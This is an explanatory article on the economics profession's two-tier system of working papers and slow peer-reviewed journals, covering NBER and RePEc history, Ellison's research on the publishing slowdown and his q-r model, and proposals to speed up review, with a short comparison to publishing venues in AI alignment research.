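# Working papers and slow journals in economics, and whether alignment research could adopt the same two-tier system

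## What is a working paper, and what is the journal for?

Most specialists in economics have read a new result, or heard its author present it, long before a journal publishes it. They read it as a working paper, a complete manuscript that its authors make public before peer review, usually in a numbered series, and continue to revise. In peer review, outside experts read a manuscript and advise a journal whether to publish it. Some organisations call their working papers discussion papers, and most other fields call them preprints.

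The journal article follows the working paper, often years later, when people who work on the subject already know its findings. Acceptance still matters a great deal to authors. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2021), a study of how slowly economics journals work, explains that from the day of acceptance they can list the publication on a CV, which counts heavily for anyone seeking a permanent post. Acceptance may also help with journalists, who often ask whether a study has passed peer review, and it gives an economist standing as an expert witness or policy adviser. Economics therefore has a two-tier system, in which working papers spread research and journal articles certify it.

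### From mimeographs to RePEc

Economists circulated drafts long before they had numbered working paper series. A department would type a manuscript, copy it on a mimeograph (a cheap stencil duplicator) and mail the copies to economists elsewhere, which is why older bibliographies contain so many entries marked "mimeo". Anyone who wasn't sent a copy had to write to ask for one or wait for the journal to publish the paper.

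The best-known numbered series belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit founded in 1920. The labour economist Robert Michael launched it in 1973 to circulate research before journals published it and to distribute data appendices and similar material, according to NBER's *Working Paper Series Crosses 30,000 Mark*. The NBER issued 41 papers in the first year. They had bright yellow covers and were mailed in occasional packets to libraries, leading departments and research institutes.

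The working paper series grew under Martin Feldstein, a Harvard professor who became the NBER's president in 1977. According to NBER's *History*, it held 142 papers then and more than 14,000 when he stepped down in 2008. Feldstein turned a staff of about 30 researchers into a network of nearly 1,000 university economists, and he closed the NBER's own journals while he was building up the working papers. He also started the Summer Institute, a yearly gathering where economists present unfinished work to each other. About 60 researchers came in 1978, and the NBER now counts more than 3,600. Every Monday, the NBER emails roughly 25 new working papers to more than 50,000 subscribers.

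At first, nobody treated these papers as a permanent record. When NBER staff began scanning the old printed papers for the web, they found almost 100 missing from their files. They recovered about 60 from a Harvard library and many of the others from MIT. The 132-page Working Paper Number 1 turned up in the library of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

The internet made the mailing list unnecessary. In 1993 Thomas Krichel set up NetEc, an early online collection of economics papers, and Bob Parks opened an archive at Washington University in St. Louis where economists could deposit their own. Neither became the profession's central store, and the system that prevailed, RePEc (Research Papers in Economics), doesn't have one. Krichel and four others agreed on its principles at a meeting in Guildford, England, in May 1997. Each university, central bank or institute keeps its papers on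 its own site and describes them in a common format, and RePEc's services gather the descriptions into one searchable index. According to RePEc's chronology, the index passed 100,000 works in August 2000, one million in January 2011 and four million in May 2022. SSRN, the Social Science Research Network, has instead hosted papers itself since 1994. Economists today often have the same paper on a personal page, on SSRN and in one or two numbered series.

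### Who may post, and what anyone checks

The prestigious series select people. They do very little to select papers.

A paper needs at least one NBER-affiliated author to enter the NBER series. *Publishing Economics*, an NBER working paper, has three authors, but only Hamermesh lists an NBER affiliation on the title page. Candidates for affiliation need a nomination and a primary academic post in North America, and in recent years the NBER has chosen about 65 a year from more than 350 nominees. In its 2026 round it appointed 16 Research Associates, who must have tenure, and 49 Faculty Research Fellows, who do not yet have it, bringing the total to 1,908 affiliates.

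An NBER affiliate faces few obstacles to issuing a working paper. Authors must disclose any financial or other interest that bears on the work. Hadavand and colleagues state on their cover page that Wilson drew a salary as editor of an economics journal. The paper must also contain no policy recommendations, a restriction that the NBER's founders imposed on all its research. Under a resolution of the NBER board, the president must run an internal check for such recommendations, and every working paper must carry a disclaimer that it has not gone through the board's review. For the purposes of that resolution, a working paper is not a publication. A reader can infer from an NBER number that at least one author once came through a stiff competition to become an affiliate, but not that the regressions are right, because nobody at the NBER has certified them.

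Public working papers are not always free to read. According to NBER's help page *Working Papers*, visitors from high-income countries need a subscription for most papers from the last 18 months. Many economists get round this by keeping a free copy on their own site.

CEPR, the Centre for Economic Policy Research, is a European network of more than 1,800 economists that publishes over 900 discussion papers a year. Ginn Library's *CEPR Discussion Papers Online* describes the series as the first outlet for work by CEPR's Research Fellows and Affiliates. CEPR's *Membership Brochure* (2023) also offers organisations a €50,000 partnership, whose benefits include naming a senior representative as an Associate Fellow, who may then publish academic papers in the series. Partners at the time included BNP Paribas and the European Central Bank.

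IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, is in liquidation, but its discussion paper series continues. IZA (2025) announced that LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, would take over the series and the network. IZA's *Submission Guidelines* restrict the series to network members writing on labour economics or closely related topics, and exclude anything already published in a journal or book. Unusually, IZA never updates, replaces or deletes a paper after circulating it, so it advises authors not to submit at a very early stage and suggests waiting until they first submit the paper to a journal. It also warns them that some journals refuse papers already released this way. CESifo (2025), another European network, also restricts its series to members, but an outsider who presents a paper at one of its conferences can become eligible.

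SSRN and arXiv are the open alternatives. Anyone can register with SSRN and upload a paper, and staff check it for basic suitability before it appears. arXiv began in physics in 1991 and has had an economics section since 2017. A newcomer there generally needs an endorsement from an established author, and volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject category. Neither site sends papers to outside experts for review. An unknown economist without connections can therefore post a working paper within days, but she will have trouble getting people to read it.

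### The journal's steps

**Submission.** An author may put a paper in several working paper series at once, and IZA, for example, places no limit on this. By firm convention, however, an author submits a paper to only one journal at a time, so after each rejection the author has to start again at another. Many journals also charge a submission fee. *Economic Inquiry*, published by the Western Economic Association International (WEAI), charges members $120 and everyone else $180, according to WEAI's *Steps to Submit a Journal Manuscript*.

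An editor reads the paper first and decides whether it is worth sending to referees. If the editor rejects it at this stage, economists call this a **desk rejection**. WEAI's editors screen all submissions this way and keep the submission fee for papers they desk reject.

**Referees.** The editor sends papers that pass the first screening to referees, outside experts who write reports and advise on the decision. WEAI's two journals hide the authors' names from the referees and the referees' names from the authors. Hiding the authors' names may not work well, because a referee can find the working paper by searching for its title, or may have attended a seminar where it was presented.

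The editor then either rejects the paper or issues a revise and resubmit (R&R), an invitation to change the paper and send it back, with no promise of acceptance. One R&R often leads to another. Hadavand and colleagues obtained the full editorial history of 241 articles that three leading journals published in 2012 and 2013. The typical article was revised twice and accepted on the third round, and nearly a quarter needed a fourth. These figures cover only published articles, so they leave out papers that were revised and then rejected.

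**Acceptance and publication.** After acceptance, the journal edits and typesets the paper and publishes the version of record, the fixed text that others are expected to cite. A venue that publishes versions of record is called archival. Many journals now put the final text online soon after acceptance, so the wait for the printed issue matters less. Once the version of record is out, the author can no longer fix a mistake quietly in the next draft, as with a working paper, and has to publish a correction.

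Economists care a great deal about which journal publishes a paper. The top five are *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. In 2021, Hadavand and colleagues put their average acceptance rate at six percent.

Economists' careers depend on both tiers, at different stages. New PhDs apply for jobs with a job market paper, the paper on which employers mainly judge them. It is usually unpublished, because journals have seldom had time to decide on it. Those who get a university post on the usual track work for a fixed trial period of several years before the university grants or refuses them tenure, a permanent position. By then, the tenure committee expects journals to have decided on their work.

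### One paper from seminar to print

The paper, author and dates in the following example are invented. The author is a doctoral student who studies whether free bus passes raise school attendance.

| Date | Step | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | She presents first results at a seminar in her department | Nothing yet |
| November 2015 | She posts the job market paper on her website and SSRN, and applies for posts | First version |
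| September 2016 | She starts as an assistant professor, joins the IZA network, adds the paper to its series and submits it to a top-five journal | Second version |
| October 2016 | Desk rejection | Second version |
| December 2016 | She submits to another top-five journal | Second version |
| May 2017 | Rejection, with two referee reports | Second version |
| July 2017 | She submits to a third journal, outside the top five | Third version, on SSRN |
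| December 2017 | First R&R | Third version |
| July 2018 | She returns the revised paper | Fourth version, on SSRN |
| December 2018 | Second R&R, with a shorter list of demands | Fourth version |
| April 2019 | She returns the paper again | Fifth version, on SSRN |
| July 2019 | Acceptance | Fifth version |
| September 2019 | The journal puts the final text online | Version of record |
| February 2020 | The printed issue appears | Version of record |

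The paper was printed nearly five years after its first seminar, and anyone interested could read it for more than four of those years. The submit-to-accept time, measured from first submission to the journal that accepted it until acceptance, was only two years, close to the average that Hadavand and colleagues report for five leading journals in 2012–13. Those two years exclude the ten months the paper spent at the two earlier journals and all the work before that.

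The many versions are a nuisance for readers. A colleague who cited the paper in 2018 may have used a main estimate that a referee later persuaded the author to drop. IZA never replaces a paper, so its copy is still the September 2016 version, and a search may well lead there first.

### The counterpart in AI alignment

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of it first appears on the Alignment Forum, a public website run together with the discussion site LessWrong. Researchers post technical work there and comment on each other's posts. The EA Forum, a neighbouring site for the effective altruism movement, officially launched in October 2018. Its founders planned it as an online hub where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join in.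 Alignment researchers also post preprints on arXiv, as most computer scientists do. Their formal outlets are mostly conferences, because that is where researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing behind current AI systems, publish their main work. The largest are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit full papers by a fixed deadline, reviewers (the equivalent of journal referees) assess them, and a decision comes within months. The field already has a fast public outlet and a slower reviewed one, but only some forum posts become formal papers, whereas economists who post working papers normally intend to send them to a journal. Whether alignment researchers could make formal publication as routine as economists have, and whether they would benefit, depends first on what economists lose and gain from having slow journals.

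## Why do economics journals take so long?

In the early 1970s, leading economics journals typically accepted a paper within six to nine months of receiving it. By the end of the 1990s, the average was about two years. Ellison (2002) traced the change in *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, using editors' reports, journal databases and, for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (QJE), old index cards. The table gives his mean times from submission to acceptance in months, including the time authors spent revising.

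| Journal | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 10.9 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 28.8 |
| *Econometrica* | 8.8 | 14.0 | 22.9 | 26.3 |
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 8.1 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| *American Economic Review* (AER) | no data | 13.5 | 12.7 | 21.1 |
| *Journal of Political Economy* (JPE) | no data | 9.5 | 13.3 | 20.3 |

The AER's 1980 figure is actually from 1979, and *Econometrica*'s figures are slightly low because they leave out the wait after the final resubmission. Lower-ranked journals slowed too. The *Journal of Econometrics* went from 9.7 months in 1980 to 25.5 in 1999.

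Ellison found that slow refereeing explained only a small part of the slowdown. *Econometrica*'s average first response took about as long in the late 1990s as in the late 1970s. The *Journal of Financial Economics* had a median first response of 34 days in 1999, the same as it had reported in 1976. Yet its mean time from submission to acceptance rose from about three months in 1974 to about 15 months in 1999.

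Economics journals came to ask for more revisions before accepting a paper. Between 1940 and 1960, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* took under four months to accept a paper, even though it had no photocopier and had to wait for one referee to return the manuscript before posting it to the next. Only five of the papers it published in 1960 had received a revise-and-resubmit (R&R). Authors that year made an average of 0.2 revisions before acceptance, compared with 2.2 in 1995. *Econometrica* sent out 45 acceptance letters in 1959 and returned only four papers for revision. A senior economist told Ellison he found it odd that young colleagues listed R&Rs on their CVs, because in his day he would have been embarrassed that something was wrong with the first version.

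Journals also came to ask for more in each revision. When the JPE asked Ellison to revise his own paper on the slowdown, he thought the request relatively small, yet the letter and reports contained more than 3,800 words of advice. The initial correspondence he found in colleagues' files for two older papers, from 1960 and 1972, contained 351 and 755 words. The sample is tiny and haphazard, but it agrees with the counts. Submit-to-accept times at the top journals rose by 12 to 18 months over the three decades. Ellison attributed most of the rise to more revision, perhaps a quarter to slower first decisions, and a smaller part to authors taking longer over each revision.

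### Explanations that fall short

Editors and colleagues suggested explanations to Ellison for why journals started asking for so much more, and he tested them using a data set of more than 5,000 papers.

There is little evidence that journals slowed down because editors stopped accepting their friends' papers with little scrutiny and began reading everyone's carefully. That change should have reduced elite departments' share of publications, but authors at the top eight departments wrote 27 percent of the pages in the AER, JPE and QJE in the 1970s and 34 percent in the 1990s. Ellison also found little sign that well-connected authors had gotten through review faster in the earlier decades.

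Part of the slowdown may have come from papers becoming harder to assess. Papers became 70 to 100 percent longer, and more of them had several authors. Each extra page was associated with about five more days in review, and in the 1990s each extra author was associated with about another month. Ellison estimated that these two effects together might explain a couple of months of the slowdown. He found no other signs of growing complexity. Economists who published in the top journals had not become more specialised, and papers moved no faster when the editor knew the subject well.

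Overworked editors don't explain the slowdown either, since submissions to the JPE had been flat since 1973 and several journals had added editors. Competition for space explains more of it. *Econometrica* published 74 full-length articles a year in the 1970s and only 46 in the 1990s, while the JPE went from 71 to 48. Publishing in a top-five journal had also become more valuable. In 1970 and 1980, articles in the leading field journals and the second-rank general journals typically drew about 30 percent fewer citations than those in the top five; by 1998 the gap was about 70 percent. Journals tended to slow down as they rose in the rankings, and from that pattern Ellison attributed three or four months of the slowdown to competition.

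The last candidate explanation, that working papers allowed journals to become slow, bears most directly on the two-tier system. Thirty years earlier, most economists learned of new research when a journal printed it. Once they could learn of it from working papers, they no longer had to wait for the journal, so journals could spend longer on certification. Meanwhile, word processors and statistical packages had made it easier for authors to make the revisions that journals requested.

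Ellison found little evidence for this argument. He spoke to current or former editors of all the top general journals, and none described a decision to lengthen the process. Most hadn't noticed that it had lengthened. The JPE's editors, who did notice, called a five-month rise over two years "a most unsatisfactory trend" in their 1981 report. Cheaper computing should also have led to more revision of empirical papers than of theoretical ones, but he saw no such difference within each journal. He concluded that costs and benefits probably explained some of the slowdown, but not much.

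That verdict may be too harsh on the working-paper explanation. Journals could have slowed down without editors deciding that they should. If readers already had the paper, they had little reason to complain about the delay, and a journal could get slower for years without anyone pressing it to stop. Interviews about deliberate policy would not reveal this. Ellison admitted that he had no particularly good way to test the idea.

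Length, coauthorship and competition together account for about five or six months of the slowdown, leaving at least half of it unexplained. Ellison suggested that the profession's norms had shifted, meaning its shared sense of what a finished paper looks like and how much a referee may fairly demand. He acknowledged that this was a label for the part he couldn't explain, and compared it to the way economists attribute unexplained wage gaps to discrimination. His suggestion leaves open why the norms changed.

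### The q-r theory

Ellison (2002), in *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, tried to supply the missing reason with a mathematical model, which he called the q-r theory. It gives each paper two kinds of quality. The first, *q*, is the importance of the main idea, roughly what a lecturer would take from the paper to teach a graduate class. The second, *r*, covers everything referees usually ask authors to improve: robustness checks, extensions, generality, clearer exposition, a fuller discussion of related work. A paper deserves publication if

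α*q* + (1 − α)*r* ≥ *z*

Here *z* is the bar, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the profession places on ideas. Rearranging the rule shows that a referee will demand polish of (*z* − α*q*) / (1 − α) from a paper with an idea of quality *q*.

Each author in the model divides a fixed amount of time between developing an idea and revising the paper. Referees see the idea and report how much polish it would need, and the author revises. The editor then fills the journal with the best papers by the prevailing standard. A crucial assumption is that revision can raise a paper's polish, *r*, but not the quality of its idea, *q*.

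The model does not determine α. If everyone believes that ideas matter most, authors spend their time on ideas and referees judge accordingly, so the belief sustains itself. The same happens if everyone believes that polish matters most. Two disciplines with the same talent and technology could therefore settle on different standards.

To see what a change in α does, suppose the bar is 0.55 and consider two invented papers. One has a strong idea and a rough execution (*q* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3), and the other has a modest idea and a lot of polish (*q* = 0.4, *r* = 0.8).

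| Weight on ideas (α) | Strong, rough paper scores | Modest, polished paper scores | Polish demanded of the strong idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70, accept | 0.48, reject | none |
| 0.6 | 0.60, accept | 0.56, accept | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.50, reject | 0.64, accept | 0.38 |

As the weight on ideas falls, the author with the strong idea goes from needing no revision at all to failing unless she does more. (Ellison's bar moves with α so that the journal always has the right number of papers. The example holds it still to keep the arithmetic short.)

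In Ellison's model, α falls because academics think their own work is slightly better than it is. Referees learn the standard from the reports they receive on their own papers and from editors' decisions on papers they have refereed. An author who receives a report believes her draft was more polished than it was, so after making the improvements the referee wants, she concludes that the standard is higher than it is. She then applies that inflated standard when she referees someone else's paper.

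In the middle row of the table, α is 0.6. If referees have come to think that the bar is 0.57, they expect the modest, polished paper to fail, because it scores 0.56. But the journal has pages to fill, so the editor accepts it. The referees can explain the decision by supposing that polish counts for more than they had thought, since with α at 0.57 the paper scores 0.572 and clears the bar. (In the full model they also lower their estimate of the bar a little.) Surprises like this nearly always involve papers with middling ideas that their authors have polished as much as they could, because authors with excellent ideas do only the revision they need. Each surprise therefore leads referees to put more weight on polish. They still overrate their own work, so in the next period the bar they apply is again slightly too high.

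In Ellison's simulation, the journal accepts 30 percent of papers and authors overrate their own polish by only 0.01. The weight on ideas falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in about 200 periods. With these settings it stops falling at about 0.34, where no idea is good enough to guarantee acceptance, however much its author revises.

The model shows that standards can creep upwards for decades without anybody intending it and without any change in the outside world. It is much less certain that this happened in economics. A period in the simulation has no length in years, and Ellison didn't measure α for any real journal. He also conceded that many small changes to the assumptions would remove the range of possible norms on which the drift depends. Overconfidence isn't essential, though, since referees who pad their reports to impress editors would produce the same drift. He ended hopefully, arguing that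 if the standard is arbitrary, a profession could discuss what it wants and agree on a better one.

### Who holds the paper

Hadavand and colleagues compared how long articles in economics and other fields took from submission to acceptance in 2012–13 and 2020. Economics was by far the slowest in both periods.

| Field | Mean, 2012–13 | Median, 2012–13 | Slowest tenth took at least | Mean, 2020 | Median, 2020 | Slowest tenth took at least |
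|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 24.7 | 21 | 42 | 26.4 | 22 | 50 |
| Other social sciences | 12.8 | 12 | 22 | 14.4 | 13 | 24 |
| Natural sciences | 5.8 | 5 | 9 | 7.2 | 6 | 13 |

The economics rows cover four of the top five and the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, with 535 articles in the first period and 308 in the second. "Other social sciences" means one leading political science journal and two in psychology, and "natural sciences" means *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). These are small sets of prominent journals, so we can't generalize from the table to whole disciplines. Still, the gaps are wide. An economics article with a typical wait in 2020 would have been among the slowest 15 percent in the other social science journals and the slowest 3 percent in the two natural science journals. The longest wait in the economics sample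 for 2012–13 was seven years and five months.

Selectivity doesn't explain the delay well. The top five economics journals accepted 6 percent of submissions in 2021, compared with 8 percent at *Nature*, 10 percent at the three other social science journals and 15 percent at PNAS. *Nature* is nearly as selective as the top five but reaches decisions in a quarter of the time. *Nature* and PNAS publish shorter papers and come out almost weekly, so the psychology and political science journals are a fairer comparison, but the economics journals still take about twice as long as those do.

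A low acceptance rate needn't mean a long wait for most authors, either. The top five journals now reject roughly half of their submissions at the desk, without sending them to referees. The share ranges from 43 percent at *Econometrica* to 63 percent at the QJE, and in the experience of Hadavand and colleagues, these rejections usually come within a week. Until the 1990s the top five hardly ever rejected papers this way, and the AER refused to on principle because its board thought the profession's own journal should be open to everyone.

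The long delays fall on papers that are eventually accepted. Hadavand and colleagues used the editorial histories of the 241 top-five articles from 2012–13 to separate the months a paper spent with editors and referees from the months its authors spent revising it. In the middle tenth of articles, ranked by speed, the journal and the authors each held the paper for 10 months. In the slowest tenth, the journal held it for 18 months and the authors for 26.

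Authors cause more of the worst delays than journals do. After the first decision, authors kept 56 percent of articles for more than six months and a quarter for more than a year. Even in a fourth round, when little should have been left to fix, authors took more than three months on nine of the 52 papers. Seniority and previous citations did not predict which authors would be slow. Papers with at least one female author took about two and a half months longer to revise, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

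Authors' revision time accounts for over half of the variation in delay at two of the three journals Hadavand and colleagues studied, and in the pooled sample. They write that this is true of all three journals, but their own table shows that at the third, authors' time accounts for about a quarter of the variation and the journal's own handling for nearly half. An editor there who wants to reduce delays would do better to look first at how the journal handles papers.

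This is more compatible with Ellison's findings than it may seem. He asked why the average paper took longer in 1999 than in 1970, and traced most of the increase to journals' demands for revision. Hadavand and colleagues asked why some papers took longer than others in the same two years. After an R&R, the paper goes back to authors who have teaching, other projects and, usually, no deadline. The more often a journal asks for revisions, the more the authors' pace affects how long publication takes.

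The figures also exclude time spent at journals that rejected the paper. Less prestigious journals have shorter submit-to-accept times, but many of their articles have already spent months at one or more top-five journals. For those articles, the total time from first submission to acceptance may be longer than the table suggests.

### What the extra rounds buy

The wait might be worth it if slow publication made papers better. Hadavand and colleagues tested this by counting how often other scholars cited each of the 241 articles in every year up to 2020. The average was about eight citations a year. They compared articles within the same journal and controlled for subject, number of authors, length and how well known the authors already were.

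Articles that went through more rounds of review tended to be cited more. Compared with articles that the journal accepted in the second round, those that needed a third received about 1.8 more citations a year and those that needed a fourth about 4.0 more, though both estimates fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because a few very highly cited articles distort the average, the researchers also estimated the relationship for the median article. Those differences were smaller, at about 1.0 and 1.3 citations a year, but both were statistically significant.

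Among articles with the same number of rounds, each extra month the authors spent revising went with 0.14 fewer citations a year. An extra year of revising would correspond to 1.7 fewer citations a year, compared with an average of eight. An extra month at the journal made no measurable difference. Slower revision went with fewer citations only among empirical and other non-theoretical articles; for the 83 theory papers, time was unrelated to citations.

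These findings don't prove that another round improves a paper or that slow revision makes one worse, because nobody assigned papers to rounds at random. An editor may keep sending back a paper because its idea is exciting but its execution is poor, and readers would have cited such a paper heavily anyway. A slow author may be repairing a weak paper, or other researchers may have moved on from the topic by the time the journal publishes. Hadavand and colleagues consider the repair explanation implausible, partly because journals' first response times barely predict how long authors then take. But a journal's speed is a poor guide to how much work a paper needs.

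The sample also leaves out papers that journals rejected after revision, and citations measure attention, which is a different thing from being right.

On the safest reading, the study gives some support for reviewing an empirical paper a second or third time, but not for letting it sit between reviews. A journal seeking reform could therefore cut the idle months and keep the rounds of review.

### Speeding journals up

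In 2007, *Economic Inquiry* began letting authors choose a no-revisions track, on which the journal simply accepts or rejects the paper. Hadavand and colleagues examined 835 articles that the journal published between 2009 and 2018, along with records of 5,178 rejections. Acceptance rates were similar, at 15.9 percent on the no-revisions track and 14.9 percent on the regular one. First decisions also took about as long on both tracks. The no-revisions track saved time by avoiding the longest delays. The slowest tenth of accepted papers took at least 7.5 months on that track, compared with at least 17 months on the regular one.

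The fast-track articles received slightly more citations, about 0.4 to 0.5 more a year. More successful authors were more likely to choose the fast track and may have sent it their cleaner papers, so this doesn't show that revision does harm. But it does give us less reason to worry that papers published without revision would be noticeably worse. Within the regular track, a third or later round brought no extra citations, although it did at the top five journals. That difference may be due to better referees at the top journals, or to chance.

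Only 19 percent of the published articles had come through the fast track. Most authors evidently preferred to keep the possibility of being asked to revise and resubmit, since this gives a paper with a fixable fault a second chance that the fast track doesn't offer. Authors five to ten years past the PhD, many with a tenure decision approaching, were most drawn to the quick answer.

The American Economic Association created *AER: Insights* to publish shorter papers with little or no revision. The 64 articles it published in 2020 and 2021 took four months on average from submission to acceptance, and nine out of ten took five months or less. No other journal in these comparisons had such predictable decision times. However, the articles average 17 pages, against about 29 in the three top-five journals that supplied data, and many economics papers can't be cut to that length without losing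 the checks that referees would ask for. The journal shows that a prestigious outlet can be fast if it chooses papers that need little work. Even so, the average time from submission to publication was almost 15 months.

When a journal rejects a paper, the next one usually commissions new referee reports instead of using the old ones. The *American Economic Journals*, published by the same association as the AER, let authors submit the old reports with the paper, which Hadavand and colleagues call "cascading referee reports". At one of these journals, *AEJ: Applied*, 26 of the 80 articles from 2020 and 2021 arrived with earlier reports, nearly all from the AER. Those articles took 10 months to accept, compared with 15 for the others.

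Those five months overstate the benefit. Authors choose whether to send the reports, and the ones who do presumably have favorable reports whose only criticism is that the paper isn't important enough for the AER. Such papers would have gotten through review more easily anyway. The 10 months also leave out the time the AER's referees took to write the reports. Even so, passing the reports on seems to have little downside. It spares the second set of referees some work, and many rejections are based on how interesting an editor finds the paper rather than on errors.

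Time limits on revisions target the months when nobody is working on the paper. The *American Journal of Agricultural Economics* has no firm deadline, but its R&R letter asks authors to return the paper within six months. Its median submit-to-accept time in 2020 was 10 months, while six leading field journals of similar standing had medians of 12 to 19 months. Agricultural economists may be faster for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that the letter helps. Hadavand and colleagues would enforce the six-month limit, because they think few revisions take that much actual work. A team that has to collect new data might need longer, and an editor could grant it an extension.

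The same authors propose a three-month limit for referees, after which the editor should ask somebody else. Older research by Hamermesh found that almost two-thirds of the people a journal approached agreed to referee and finished within three months, while 5 percent vanished. Paying referees to be punctual sped up only a few reports that were already nearly on time. One of the three top-five journals in the 2012–13 data does enforce a three-month limit in practice. Its articles took 15 months on average to reach acceptance, compared with 25 and 26 at the other two, and the time they spent with editors and referees varied little from paper to paper.

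In Ellison's data, the QJE's time from submission to acceptance had reached 22 months when the journal changed its editorial staff in 1991. The average fell to 13.4 months by 1995 and 11.6 by 1997, even though authors were revising their papers more often, 2.2 times in 1995 compared with 1.7 in 1990. The new editors answered first submissions faster and judged many of the revised versions without going back to the referees. Ellison thought the speed may have helped the journal attract better papers and climb to the top of the citation rankings.

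We can't tell from one journal's speedup whether faster procedures or unusually energetic editors caused it. But it happened at a top-five journal, with full-length papers and no fewer revisions, so it is the closest thing economics has to a demonstration that the two-year wait is avoidable. The other four journals could have followed this example during the rest of the decade, but Ellison's figures show that all four were slower in 1999 than in 1990.

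## What does a working paper accomplish before publication?

Economists can read, cite and criticise a working paper during the two years that a leading journal takes to accept it. Ellison, who had earlier documented the slowdown, released *Is Peer Review in Decline?* (2007) as an NBER working paper four years before *Economic Inquiry* published it. Davis discussed its argument on a publishing blog in *The End of Peer Review* (2008), when the paper was available only from the NBER, SSRN and Ellison's home page. In the final manuscript, Ellison (2009) thanks Davis and another blogger, the economist Greg Mankiw, for helping to spread the paper.

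### Claiming a result

Posting a working paper puts a public date on the result. In *Double-blind in light of the internet*, Holm (2011) argues that this makes it harder for others to claim the finding or use it without citing it. The AER printed Marko Terviö's *The Difference That CEOs Make* in June 2008, but Holm found a working paper by two other economists, dated July 2006, that already cites it as "Tervio (2003)". He offers priority as a motive for posting early but doesn't measure how often an early date settles a dispute.

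Holm searched the web for earlier traces of 44 articles from two 2008 issues of the AER. Of these, 36 (82 percent) had been working papers first, on average 33 months before print. At the lower-ranked *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* (JEBO), 30 of 43 articles had been working papers, on average 47 months before print. The AER took about 23 months from receiving a paper to printing it, so a typical AER working paper was public about ten months before the journal received it.

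### Seminars and discussants

Posting a draft can also bring comments and invitations to present it. Economics departments hold regular seminars where a visitor presents unfinished work for an hour or more while the audience interrupts with questions and objections. Many conferences appoint a discussant, an economist who reads one paper beforehand and gives a prepared critique after the author's talk. Like referees, seminar audiences and discussants can spot a weak assumption or a missing check, and they can do it before the author submits. But they can't stop publication, and the author can ignore them. A discussant speaks under her own name with the author in the room, which may make her gentler than an anonymous referee.

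Seminar organisers are more likely to invite someone whose work they have heard of. Well-connected authors also find it easier to get private comments. Ellison's acknowledgements name five economists who commented on his paper, including Susan Athey and Andrei Shleifer, who both won the Clark Medal, a leading prize for economists under 40. A new lecturer at a little-known university who sent them a draft would probably get no reply.

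Big conferences have room for many more speakers, but those speakers may get few listeners. The annual meeting in January 2011 drew 9,900 registrants and had 523 scholarly sessions, according to the American Economic Association's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2011). Of the 1,503 people who answered a survey about it, 43 percent were on the programme. The median respondent went to only two to four sessions, and 19 percent went to none. Job interviews took up much of people's time, with 34 percent of respondents interviewing candidates and 19 percent there as candidates.

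### Citations, reporters and officials

Working papers made up 3 percent of the citations in the AER and *Econometrica* in 1960 and 14 percent in 2002, according to a count by Ofer Azar that Ellison cites. Most citations go to work more than ten years old, which journals have had plenty of time to publish, so working papers must make up a much larger share of citations to recent research. In Holm's sample, the average AER article already had 23.8 citations on Google Scholar around the time of publication. The average JEBO article had 3.8, even though its authors had posted it earlier.

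Articles that began as working papers also collect more citations. Wohlrabe's *Do Working Papers Increase Journal Citations?* examined 3,167 articles that five top journals published between 2000 and 2010, and found that those with an earlier working paper had about 25 percent more citations. Some of that gap may reflect who posts working papers, since readers might have cited NBER affiliates heavily even without one.

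But the true difference could be larger than 25 percent if Wohlrabe's comparison group contains articles whose working papers he missed. In *Working Paper, Journalartikel und Zitierungen*, Bürgi and Wohlrabe (2021) found working papers for only about 55 percent of top-five articles, a much smaller share than Holm found at the AER.

Reporters also cover working papers. *Congestion on the Information Superhighway*, a study of the NBER series, found that each paper got less media attention and fewer downloads when the NBER released more papers in the same week. So some of the coverage must come soon after release, long before most journals have made a decision.

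The evidence on policymakers is less direct. FHI 360's *Public health vs. social science* compared how quickly researchers in the two fields release their findings. Social scientists released theirs about as fast as public health researchers did, but in working papers, and the journal articles followed almost two years later. An official who read only journals would get the social scientists' results that much later. The comparison has no data on whether officials read the working papers or act on them.

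### Do leading economists still need journals?

Ellison suspected that working papers had come to reach readers well enough that some economists could do without journals. He compared the number of articles published in 1990–93 and 2000–03 in the top five journals and in 13 leading field journals, which specialise in areas such as labour or finance. The table covers the five highest-rated departments on his list: Harvard, Chicago, MIT, Stanford and Princeton. Coauthors share the credit for a paper, so the counts include fractions.

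| Authors and journals | 1990–93 | Share of articles | 2000–03 | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five departments, field journals | 86.4 | 4.0% | 71.2 | 2.7% |
| Five departments, top-five journals | 167.8 | 13.4% | 164.3 | 14.4% |
| Harvard alone, top-five journals | 49.0 | 3.9% | 32.1 | 2.8% |

By the early 2000s, economists in these departments were publishing less than one paper each per decade in the 13 field journals. They still published in the top five journals. Only Harvard's department had cut back sharply there, and it published as much as before in the QJE, which it edits.

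Ellison argues that once the internet let well-known economists reach readers without journals, a journal could offer them only certification, which was often worth little. He suggests comparing an author's latest article in a journal with their newest working paper. If you can't tell which is likely to be better, the journal is adding hardly anything to that author's reputation.

He tested this explanation against three others: that competitors had crowded out the leading departments, that the field journals had declined in quality, and that slow reviewing had discouraged authors.

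The crowding-out explanation fits Harvard badly. Ellison compared the CVs of its six tenured economists under 40 in 1993 with those of the five in 2003. Over four years, the later group averaged 22 publications each and the earlier group 16. But the later group had published fewer articles in field journals (0.5 each, down from 1.4, after dividing credit among coauthors) and far more in conference volumes and similar outlets (7.5, up from 1.1). Eleven people are a tiny sample, but the citation data fit the explanation badly too. Citations per Harvard economist in 21 journals rose from 18.9 in 1994 to 31.2 in 2004, and Harvard's articles in top journals didn't account for the rise.

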